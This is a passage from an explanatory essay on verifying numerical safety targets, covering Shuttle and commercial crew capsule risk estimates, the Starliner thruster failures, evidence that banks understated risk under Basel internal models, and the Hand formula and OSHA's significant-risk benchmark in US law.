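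The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, to roughly 1 in 17. The risk later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the fuel tank, because more debris struck the Shuttle during launch. In 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the Shuttle broke up on its return. NASA's stated estimate at the time was 1 in 145, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*. By the Shuttle's retirement in 2011, the estimate was 1 in 90.

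NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, held constant, it would have been 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure and fits the engineers' well.

It is less informative about the early flights. If the risk really was 1 in 10, the chance that the first 24 missions would all succeed was

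0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%

so NASA was lucky to get that far. But one loss in 25 flights also fits a risk of 1 in 100, which would produce at least one loss 22% of the time. The retrospective figure comes from a model that analysts built after learning which parts had failed, and they may have rated those parts as more dangerous than they were.

### Whether the number was to blame

Benjamin and colleagues estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown just before Challenger. They took the retrospective model and lowered the probabilities of the two kinds of failure that destroyed the Shuttles, since analysts in 1986 would have underestimated both. The result was about 1 in 50, roughly a fifth of the retrospective risk. That is still too low, but it is 2,000 times higher than the managers' figure, so nearly all of the managers' error came from how they produced their number.

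Feynman thought the number's worst effect was to encourage ordinary citizens to fly as if the Shuttle were as safe as an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was one of the people who died on Challenger.

But in Feynman's account, managers justified flights by claiming a safety margin. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber booster seal a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when technicians cut it one full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. The officials' argument did not depend on a probability of losing the Shuttle, so a ban on such probabilities would not have prevented it.

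NASA also weakened a rule that did not depend on probabilities. At first it seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to individual parts and stopped counting a cracked turbine blade as a failure. It then certified one set of blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at that point. About two-thirds of the sets that ran longer had cracked. Feynman concluded that NASA altered such criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that it could certify flights in time. Anyone could have checked this rule against test records, so replacing a probability with something measurable does not by itself prevent gaming.

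### How NASA set the limit for commercial capsules

After retiring the Shuttle, NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules that would take astronauts to the International Space Station. The 2014 contracts were worth up to $6.8 billion in total. They required the mean estimate of the probability of "loss of crew" to be no higher than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Loss of crew means death or permanent disability for at least one person on board. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed the 1 in 270 figure in *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018).

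NASA had first set a more lenient threshold of 1 in 150, in a safety memo of May 2011. A breach would trigger a review of whether to end the programme. NASA then chose stricter values for its contracts. It wanted the capsules to be significantly safer than the Shuttle and the companies to work on the most dangerous parts of their designs, according to the *Annual Report for 2017* (January 2018) of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that advises NASA. The contract figure is a third of the Shuttle's final 1 in 90, even though the capsules stay in orbit for months and the Shuttle usually stayed for about two weeks.

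NASA later divided the 1 in 270 into parts. The vehicle alone could have a risk of up to 1 in 200, and measures such as inspecting it in orbit would have to make up the difference:

1/200 − 1/270 ≈ 0.13%

The inspections and other measures therefore had to remove about a quarter of the vehicle's risk. Launch and return together could account for at most 1 in 500, which left about 1 in 330 for the months in orbit.

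Nobody could confirm these figures by flying. By the rule of three, it would take about 810 missions without a loss to support a crew-loss probability of 1 in 270. Flown one after another at 210 days each, those missions would take more than 450 years.

### What the requirement changed

In the PRAs, the two main dangers to both capsules were damage from small meteoroids and orbital debris while docked, and parachute failure. Bergin reported in *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks* (2017) that the safety panel was also concerned about rescuing a crew from the ocean after an aborted launch.

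NASA and the companies acted on these results. Programme officials told GAO that both companies had added debris shielding to reduce the risk and improve their estimates. The companies also did extra parachute tests, and the analysis influenced the weather limits along the route where a crew might come down after an abort.

NASA planned to inspect the capsules in orbit because of the gap between 1 in 200 and 1 in 270. NASASpaceflight's *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* (2015) quotes panel minutes in which NASA committed to finding operational measures to close that gap. The suggestions included looking for damage with a robotic arm or during a spacewalk, and changing where and how the capsules docked.

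These changes are good evidence that a target can improve a design even when nobody can verify the total. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel considered the list of main dangers the most valuable part of the analysis, and warned against treating the total as an absolute measure of risk. Analysts could have produced that list without a target, but a company that has to meet one has a stronger reason to add shielding despite the extra weight.

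### Whether the companies could show that they complied

In May 2017, a member of the safety panel called the crew-loss estimates the programme's "number one safety-related concern", because both companies were struggling to reach the required value, according to *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold*. That November, the programme's deputy manager, Lisa Colloredo, said she expected both to meet it, SpaceNews reported. In its annual report, however, the panel thought that neither company would achieve 1 in 500 for launch and return, and that both would struggle to reach 1 in 200 for the whole mission without inspections.

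In 2018, GAO found that four parts of NASA planned to assess the same capsules against three different crew-loss probabilities, using different assumptions.

| Who would assess the capsule | Maximum risk | Debris model | Inspections and similar measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Counted |
| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Old | Not counted |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | Not counted |
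| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | Not counted |

NASA updated its model of orbital debris in 2014, after setting the requirement. The new model covered more orbits and debris sizes and accounted for the density of the material. This made the requirement harder to meet, although counting inspections made it easier.

Suppose a capsule's estimated risk of losing its crew is 1 in 210 with the old debris model and 1 in 180 with the new one, and that inspections remove a quarter of the risk. At the certification review, the calculated risk would be 1 in 240, and the capsule would pass comfortably. The chief safety officer would calculate 1 in 180 and fail it, and the programme office would calculate 1 in 210 and also fail it. GAO concluded that the risk NASA was accepting depended on who presented the analysis, and recommended that NASA settle the matter before certifying either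 commercial capsule.

It is arguably fair to keep the old debris model in Boeing's contract, because a company that agrees to a fixed price needs to know how its customer will judge the result and can't control what scientists later learn about debris. But the astronauts' risk depends on the actual debris, so the old model's estimate becomes less useful as a measure of safety each time the science improves.

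### The values NASA accepted

According to a GAO follow-up, the programme documented that Boeing met its contract requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. The follow-up gives neither company's value and mentions no waiver. In May 2020, NASA told Business Insider (2020) that the chance of a fatal outcome on SpaceX's first crewed test flight was 1 in 276. NASA certified SpaceX's capsule, Crew Dragon, that November.

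A risk of 1 in 276 is only about 2% lower than 1 in 270, which is far too small a difference to be meaningful given the large uncertainties in the estimate. The 1 in 276 figure also included the benefit of inspections in orbit. If these removed about a quarter of the risk, as NASA's division of the 1 in 270 assumed, the figure for the capsule alone would be about 1 in 204. That would narrowly meet the 1 in 200 limit for the vehicle but miss by a wide margin the 1 in 270 that the programme office had told GAO it would apply without inspections. The test flight lasted about two months, so if NASA calculated the figure for that flight alone, the risk over 210 days would be higher.

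An estimate just inside the limit would be expected whether a company adjusted its analysis until the capsule passed or added shielding until it passed and then stopped to avoid further expense and weight. The documented design changes show that some of the improvement was real. The choice of debris model and the counting of inspections could also bring the estimate within the limit without any change to the capsule, and the published values do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

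Benjamin and colleagues had proposed adding a margin to the risk calculated by a PRA, to allow for dangers it misses. They drew on the history of the Shuttle and several other rockets, and suggested a margin that depends on how new the technology is and how much pressure its builders are under. The table applies their margins to a calculated risk of 1 in 276.

| Type of programme | Margin, as a multiple of the calculated risk | Total risk |
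|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | 1 in 276 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure | About 1 | 1 in 138 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 1 in 55 |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, safety a much lower priority | Up to 9 | 1 in 28 |

To meet 1 in 270 with a margin of 4, a company would need a calculated risk of 1 in 1,350. The margins are rough because they come from a handful of programmes, and no company is likely to put itself in the last row. But they show that a new capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 276 probably had a real risk well above the limit on its first flights. This is why NASA's safety panel asked for a healthy margin in 2014, when it reviewed the agency's own new rocket and capsule.

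### Starliner's crewed flight in 2024

Boeing's Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As the capsule approached the space station, five of its thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them, and Starliner docked. NASA decided not to risk bringing the astronauts home in Starliner, and their trip, planned for eight days, lasted until they returned on a Crew Dragon in March 2025.

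Starliner returned without a crew, and a different thruster, this one in the crew module, failed on the way. That left only one thruster to control the capsule's rotation about one axis. NASA's investigators wrote that losing it "would have resulted in a loss of crew", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). In February 2026, NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

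Four months before Starliner first flew, NASA accepted that Boeing met the crew-loss requirement. Thrusters failed on that first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, and on a second in 2022. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, and the investigators concluded that doing so mischaracterised its severity.

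In its report for 2017, the safety panel did not list thrusters among the main dangers. Boeing's analysts may have included thruster failures and given them a low probability. But a thruster that runs hotter than it did in tests may fail much more often, and heat can disable several thrusters at once, including the backups.

One flight without a death cannot disprove an estimate of 1 in 270, but a near miss provides some evidence against it. Suppose a crew dies in 1 out of 10 flights in which a capsule is down to its last thruster for one axis. A total risk of 1 in 270 would then allow at most one such flight in 27, even if nothing else could kill the crew. Starliner had one such flight in its first three. At a rate of 1 in 27, that would happen about 11% of the time. The investigators' findings about the thrusters' qualification are stronger evidence, because they undermine the data needed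 to support a low estimate.

The requirement also gave Boeing little reason to look for this kind of problem. A company can improve its estimate by adding shielding against debris the model already includes. If it finds a danger the model omits, its estimate gets worse and it may have to redesign the capsule.

NASA blamed a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification, leadership mistakes and a breakdown in culture. The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme had left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft, Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and the programme accepted more risk because it wanted two successful suppliers. NASA had therefore accepted a risk estimate that it did not understand the spacecraft well enough to check.

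During the arguments over whether the astronauts should return in Starliner, some staff felt that NASA had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Nothing in The Space Review's account suggests that either side relied on the 1-in-270 figure. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, has since set conditions for flying crew on Starliner, none of which is a probability. NASA must first understand and correct the technical causes, fully qualify the propulsion system and carry out the appropriate recommendations.

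## Bank capital rules that rely on banks' own risk estimates

Under the international Basel II standards, a bank's losses should exceed its capital with a probability of only 0.1% a year. Capital is the funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Large banks may supply their own estimates of how likely their borrowers are to default, and a lower estimate means they need less capital. Bank loans provide much better evidence than NASA's published figures, which could not show how much a company had improved its capsule and how much it had only adjusted its analysis. Borrowers default often enough for researchers to compare the banks' estimates with the results.

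### The solvency target and the formula

The Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, sets standards that national authorities turn into law. Its first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of an ordinary company loan, however sound the company was. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to riskier companies without holding more capital.

In Basel II, published in 2004, the committee let banks with approved risk models calculate a separate requirement for each loan. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the formula. Without its adjustment for the length of the loan, the capital required per euro lent is

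K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD]

| Term | Meaning | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability that the borrower defaults within a year | The bank |
| LGD | Share of the loan that the bank loses in a default | The regulator, or the bank in the advanced version |
| R | How closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy | The regulator |
| 0.999 | Required probability that capital is sufficient for a year | The regulator |
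| N and G | The bell curve's cumulative probability, and its inverse | Standard mathematics |

In the underlying model, a borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below a threshold, represented by G(PD). That value changes partly with the economy and partly with the borrower's own luck. The formula calculates the share of borrowers who would default in the economy's worst year in a thousand, then subtracts the average default rate, because interest and provisions should cover ordinary losses.

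Suppose that R is 0.2, LGD is 45% and the bank estimates a default probability of 1%. G(0.01) is −2.326 and G(0.999) is 3.090, so the expression inside N is

(−2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090) ÷ 0.894 ≈ −1.056

N(−1.056) is about 14.6%, the default rate in the worst year. The required capital is 0.45 × (14.6% − 1%), or about 6.1% of the loan.

| Estimated default probability | Default rate in the worst year | Capital required |
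|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 3.9% |

Halving the PD estimate from 1% to 0.5% frees €2.2 million of capital on a €100 million loan. If 1% was the correct figure, a bank with many such loans would run out of capital about once in 180 years instead of once in 1,000, even if the rest of the model was right. Under the committee's rule for R, R rises as PD falls, so the saving is smaller and the requirement would drop from 5.9% to 4.2%.

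The committee acknowledged that 99.9% might seem rather high. It chose that level partly to provide a safety margin against errors in the banks' estimates and in the model.

No bank has a long enough record to verify the target, which by the rule of three would take 3,000 years without a failure. Combining the records of many banks would help less than combining those of reactors because, in the model, all borrowers depend on the same economy. If 100 banks with similar loans only just met the target, they would all run out of capital in the same year. Thirty years of records from 100 banks would therefore be closer to 30 independent observations than to 3,000.

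### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 banks, of which 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. The banks estimated default probabilities for both, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected their capital requirements.

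The study compared risk estimates for the same company in the same year from banks whose loans to it fell under different capital rules. Estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical loan, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

They also compared the estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. For loans where the estimates affected capital requirements, the estimates were too low every year. For the same banks' other loans, the estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. A recession alone would not explain this difference.

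The researchers divided the loans under the new rules into four equal groups. Relative to the estimates, the errors were largest for the borrowers that banks rated as safest.

| Estimated default probability | Actual defaults relative to estimate | Capital required per €100 of unsecured loan | Capital required at actual default rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
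| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks' estimates were furthest off where they were low, which is also where banks had the most to gain, because a small cut in a low estimate reduces required capital much more than the same cut in a high one. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company.

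The regulators deliberately set the formula so that banks using it would need slightly less capital on average, to compensate them for the cost of building the models. Behn and colleagues allowed for this by also applying the new formula to loans under the old rules.

The banks underestimated risk mainly on new loans. In 2009, default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. A loan officer might have left out doubts about a company's managers, which supervisors could not easily check. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new rules, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. Behn and colleagues compare the result with Goodhart's law, because the estimates became less accurate once capital requirements depended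 on them.

The banks may not have known their estimates were too low. Suppose three banks honestly put a company's default probability at 0.5%, 1% and 1.5%. The first bank offers the best terms and wins the business, so only the lowest estimate enters the records. A bank that lends mainly where its model is too optimistic will underestimate its risk without intending to.

Behn and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because banks charged more interest on the loans whose estimates affected capital, at 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%. A bank that believed these borrowers were safer would have little reason to charge them more. This is the study's best evidence that banks knew about the risk, but the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They conclude that banks used their discretion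 to reduce capital, but say their paper is not about outright fraud.

### Different banks' estimates for the same borrower

In the United States, banks often share large loans, and the biggest banks report their risk estimates for these loans to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for about 7,600 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. One bank's default estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it.

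Banks with less capital reported lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimated default probabilities were on average 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in these estimates between banks with little capital and those with plenty reached about one percentage point. A gap of that size could change the required capital for a typical loan by a third.

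Low risk estimates are unlikely to be the cause of low capital ratios, because a low estimate raises a bank's reported ratio. Managers who are relaxed about risk might explain both the low capital and the low estimates. But the link remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times, which removes the effect of any lasting attitude.

Plosser and Santos did not check the estimates against defaults, so the study cannot show which banks were wrong. The banks with low estimates may have been right and the others too cautious, and if all the banks understated a risk, the median would understate it too. There is some indirect evidence against the banks with little capital, because their default estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. Plosser and Santos take this as a sign that these banks left relevant information out of their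 estimates.

Other research suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. A Federal Reserve staff study of nine banks found large differences in default estimates for shared loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently above or consistently below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues also attribute disagreements to the banks' models and private information. Some of the banks Plosser and Santos studied were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, although they could expect the same models to be used for this later.

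The German and American studies also differ on which loans had the most biased estimates. Behn and colleagues found the largest relative errors for the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that a shortage of capital had the strongest effect on estimates for risky ones. Both findings can be true, since halving an estimate of 4% changes it by more percentage points than halving one of 0.1%. But each group takes its own pattern as evidence that banks were trying to save capital, and an explanation that fits both patterns gets only limited support from either.

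### Trading losses larger than the banks predicted

For shares, bonds and other assets that a bank trades, the rules use value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the loss the bank expects to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. If a bank reports a value at risk of $50 million and loses $60 million in a day, it has breached its own estimate. An accurate model should produce an average of 0.63 breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days.

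*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) collected such figures from the public reports of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013.

| Period | Average breaches per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002 to 2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The average for the whole period looks accurate, but the models overestimated risk in calm years and greatly underestimated it during the financial crisis. UBS had 25 breaches in one quarter.

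When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had about 1.17 more breaches during that quarter, more than twice the average number. This estimate compares each bank with its own average and allows for changes that affected all banks in a quarter. Taking bigger risks should not by itself lead to more breaches, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk.

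A bank surprised by the crisis could still have both lost capital and had a bad model. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four breaches in the past year is in the green zone, while one with five to nine is in the yellow zone and faces more scrutiny and a higher capital charge. A bank in the yellow zone already faces some of these consequences, so it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it.

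This supports the idea that incentives mattered, provided the banks on either side had equally good models. But a bank reaches the yellow zone by having breaches, which may indicate a worse model. The researchers also controlled for earlier breaches, which makes it less likely that worse models explain the result but doesn't rule it out. They had no direct evidence of what anyone at the banks intended.

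Daily results help regulators check the reported figures, but chance has a large effect over a single year. With 250 trading days, an accurate model has about an 11% chance of reaching five breaches. If a bank's figures are 12% too low and its results follow a bell curve, its losses will exceed those figures on about 2% of days, yet it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

The capital penalty is also small. A bank multiplies its value at risk over ten days by 3 to get the required capital, and the multiplier rises to 4 after ten breaches. A bank that reports 30% less than its true risk would, even with the maximum penalty, need only

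0.7 × 4 = 2.8

times its true value at risk. An honest bank needs 3 times. The higher multiplier alone would not deter such a bank, so the rules depend on supervisors making it correct the model.

### What made underestimation possible and detectable

The banks produced the risk estimates themselves, and lower estimates saved them money immediately. In 2008, the capital requirement for trading averaged about $1.7 billion for the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample. Any penalty for underestimating risk came later, if at all, when the bank might find it easier to raise capital. Plosser and Santos note that there was no specified penalty for a model that predicted defaults badly.

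Errors in default estimates also take time to show. Under the Basel formula with the correlation R at 0.2, a large group of borrowers with a true default probability of 0.5% will have a default rate of 1% or more in about 13% of years because the economy is weak. A bank whose estimate is half the true rate can therefore blame one or two bad years on a recession. Many banks used more than 100 models. Supervisors examined them one at a time, with few defaults for each, and did not see the interest rates on the loans.

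Behn and colleagues could detect the problem because they combined data from many banks. In the safest quarter of their sample, which contained nearly 60,000 yearly observations of loans, the banks' estimates implied about 36 defaults, while the actual default rate implied about 315. The researchers also had estimates that did not affect the same banks' capital requirements, which showed what the banks reported when they had less to gain from a low figure.

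But these defaults can be used to check only the probabilities that banks supplied, not R or the number of borrowers who would default in the worst year in a thousand. Even with perfect default estimates, nobody could confirm that a bank would run out of capital only once in 1,000 years. Reactor owners and capsule builders also produce their own risk estimates and benefit from low ones, but they have far fewer failures to compare them with.

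### The case for internal models

Defenders of internal models argue that banks know their borrowers better than regulators do, and that safer loans should need less capital. If every company loan needs 8% capital, a bank has a reason to prefer risky borrowers who pay more interest. The Basel Committee wanted Basel II to encourage banks to adopt the more risk-sensitive methods while keeping the total amount of capital roughly the same.

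The German evidence supports part of this case. The approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not. Banks that adopted them increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, with larger increases for companies with low estimated risk, as regulators had hoped. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the ranking of risks was more useful than the estimates of their size. A bank can choose between two borrowers using only the ranking, but its capital requirement depends on the estimated size of the risk.

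Regulators could write the models themselves, which would remove the banks' direct control over them. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because supervisors already had to approve every model and banks would adapt their behaviour to any new one. They think the evidence favours simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

### Floors, leverage limits and supervision

Regulators have mostly kept internal models but limited how far the models can lower a bank's capital requirement. Basel II already had a temporary floor. In the first year, banks using the new methods had to hold at least 95% of the capital required under the 1988 accord, then 90% and 80%, according to the text published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

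In 2017, the Basel Committee agreed a permanent version, called the output floor, as part of its Basel III reforms. Once fully in force, it requires a bank's total risk-based capital to be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. For an unsecured company loan with a standard requirement of 8%, that is

0.725 × 8% = 5.8%

In the safest quarter of the German loans, the banks' own estimates gave 1.9% and actual defaults implied 6.1%, so a floor at this level would have corrected most of the error. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so high requirements on risky loans can still make up for low ones elsewhere. The reforms also set a minimum default estimate of 0.05% for company loans. This would have made little difference to the safest quarter, where the average estimate was already 0.06% and 0.53% of borrowers defaulted.

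Once the output floor determines a bank's capital requirement, reporting lower risk estimates no longer reduces it, so the bank has no reason to report them. But making safer loans doesn't reduce it either, which partly restores the problem with the 1988 rules. A higher floor therefore gives more protection against low estimates but makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk.

A leverage limit does not depend on probability estimates. Under Basel III, a bank needs capital of at least 3% of its total exposures, however safe they are. An outsider can check this ratio from the bank's accounts far more easily than they can check a default estimate. But a government bond requires as much capital as a risky loan of the same size. American regulators have since relaxed their stricter leverage rule for the largest banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said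 in October 2026 that banks were using the extra room to hold more government debt (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*).

Supervisors also estimate banks' losses themselves, using stress tests that model a severe recession. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) completed changes to make its test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. Greater transparency lets banks and the public challenge the test, but may also help banks choose assets that do well in it.

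The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025, and the floor is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. Britain scheduled its version of the reforms to start in January 2027. The United States has taken longer to settle its rules. A 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements for the affected banking groups by an estimated 16%, and a 2024 revision would have raised them by 9% for the largest groups, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

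Regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026, as a post on Columbia Law School's finance blog noted. The new proposals withdrew the 2023 version, which *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (R Street Institute, 2026) called controversial. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

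## Numerical risk benchmarks in court and in liability law

American courts have used risk figures to decide whether a regulator had good enough reasons for a rule. The figures have been less useful in accident lawsuits, where plaintiffs have used companies' own risk calculations as evidence of callousness. Courts also lack the kind of data that showed the banks' estimates were too low, because a court usually has one accident to consider and experts who disagree about how likely it was.

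### Negligence and the Hand formula

A person who sues for negligence has to show, among other things, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is negligent if

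B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He simply judged that the attendant should have been aboard during working hours.

Suppose that a safeguard would cost an AI developer $3 million a year and that a catastrophe would do $10 billion of harm.

| Reduction in the yearly probability | Expected harm avoided per year | Negligent to omit the safeguard? |
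|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | Yes |

A tenfold error in the probability reverses the result, and errors of that size are normal in estimates of AI risk. In the worked example of a misuse estimate, the 90% range extended a factor of 9 above and below the central estimate, even on favourable assumptions.

A safety target also answers a different question from the formula. The target concerns the total risk, whereas the formula concerns how much one precaution would reduce it. Suppose that a developer's risk is 1 in 20,000 a year, half of what a target of 1 in 10,000 allows, and that a $100,000 fix would halve it again. The fix would avoid expected harm of

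1/40,000 × $10 billion = $250,000 a year

so the developer is negligent without it, despite meeting the target. Another developer could miss the target after taking every precaution that is worth its cost, and the formula would not count that as negligence.

Juries seldom hear the Hand formula, because judges usually ask them whether the defendant behaved as a reasonable person would. In *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), Jaeger gave 1,046 people simple cases that stated the cost of a precaution, the probability of harm and the size of the loss in plain language. Over five experiments, participants were harsher on defendants who had skipped a precaution worth its cost, as the formula implies. But they also found the defendant's conduct more unreasonable when the probability of harm was higher, even if the precaution cost more than it would have saved. This effect persisted when participants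 were told what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. If real jurors think the same way, the probability will influence them more than the other two inputs, and for AI it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

### Breaking or meeting a standard

In most American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if lawmakers meant the law to prevent that kind of accident and to protect people like the victim. In other states it is only evidence of negligence. Compliance is usually evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still decide that a careful company would have done more.

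Courts have used numerical standards to set the duty of care when someone could measure compliance. In 1995, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania ruled in the Three Mile Island litigation that federal limits on radiation outside the plant set that duty. The two sides could argue about instrument readings and weather records. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission barred parties from litigating its reactor safety goals during the evaluation period that began in 1983.

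If a court applied a target that nobody can verify, the outcome would depend heavily on which side had the burden of proof. A plaintiff who had to show that the risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 would struggle, and so would a developer who had to show that it did not. Civil courts require proof only that a claim is more likely than not to be true, which is an easier standard to meet than 95% confidence. But this standard does not account for how bad the less likely possibilities are. In the version of the worked example with correlated errors, there was only about a 28% chance that the true risk exceeded the target, so a court using this standard would find that the developer had complied, even though the mean risk was nearly three times the target.

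The accident itself would change the estimate, though. Take the version with independent errors, where the median risk was 3 in 100,000 and σ was 1.34. If a catastrophe then happens in a year of operation, Bayes' rule multiplies the median by

e^(σ²) = e^1.8 ≈ 6

which raises it to about 1.8 in 10,000. The chance that the true risk exceeded the target rises from 18% to about 67%, so the plaintiff would now win on that point. But a negligence case is about what the developer should have known beforehand, and a fair jury would have to leave this new evidence out when judging that.

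The plaintiff also has to show that the breach caused the harm. If the risk was 3 in 10,000 and the target allowed 1 in 10,000, two-thirds of the risk was excess, so the excess probably caused the accident. If the risk was 1.5 in 10,000, only a third was excess, so it probably did not. Some courts have reasoned this way about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled a person's risk of disease.

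Courts generally treat a company's own rules as evidence of what care was possible, but not as the legal standard. Making them the standard would give companies a reason to write undemanding rules. Jurors may be less forgiving when a company breaks its own rules. Campanini, a litigation consultant, says that jurors do not always distinguish serious breaches of company policy from trivial ones, and that angry jurors award more money.

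### The benzene decision

The best-known judicial statement about how much risk is too much comes from a case about benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no level of exposure was safe and chose the lowest level it considered feasible. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) because OSHA had not first found that workers faced a significant risk under the old one.

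The leading opinion, which four of the nine justices supported, gave two examples. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. The justices left OSHA to decide what level of risk was significant. They did not require mathematical precision or anything close to scientific certainty, and they let the agency use cautious assumptions that had reputable scientific support.

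The two figures use different units, so the millionfold gap between them overstates the difference in risk. A person who has five drinks of water a day for 45 years has about 82,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the total risk is about 1 in 12,000, which is one-twelfth of the risk from the vapour. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal's comment on the case, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing".

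OSHA nevertheless adopted one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as a benchmark for significant risk, and began to estimate the risk before setting a limit. It reissued the benzene limit in 1987 with such an estimate.

| Substance and year of new limit | Extra cancers per 1,000 workers at the old limit | At the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1986 | 64 | 6.7 |
| Benzene, 1987 | 95 | 10 |
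| Methylene chloride, 1997 | 126 | 3.6 |
| Hexavalent chromium, 2006 | 101 to 351 | 10 to 45 |

At the old limits, every estimate was at least 64 times the benchmark, so even a large error would not have changed the finding that the risk was significant. The estimates stayed above the benchmark at the new limits because OSHA cannot require reductions that are not feasible. In the cotton dust case of 1981, the Supreme Court confirmed that the agency did not also have to weigh costs against benefits. The benchmark therefore determines when OSHA may regulate but does not cap the risk that remains.

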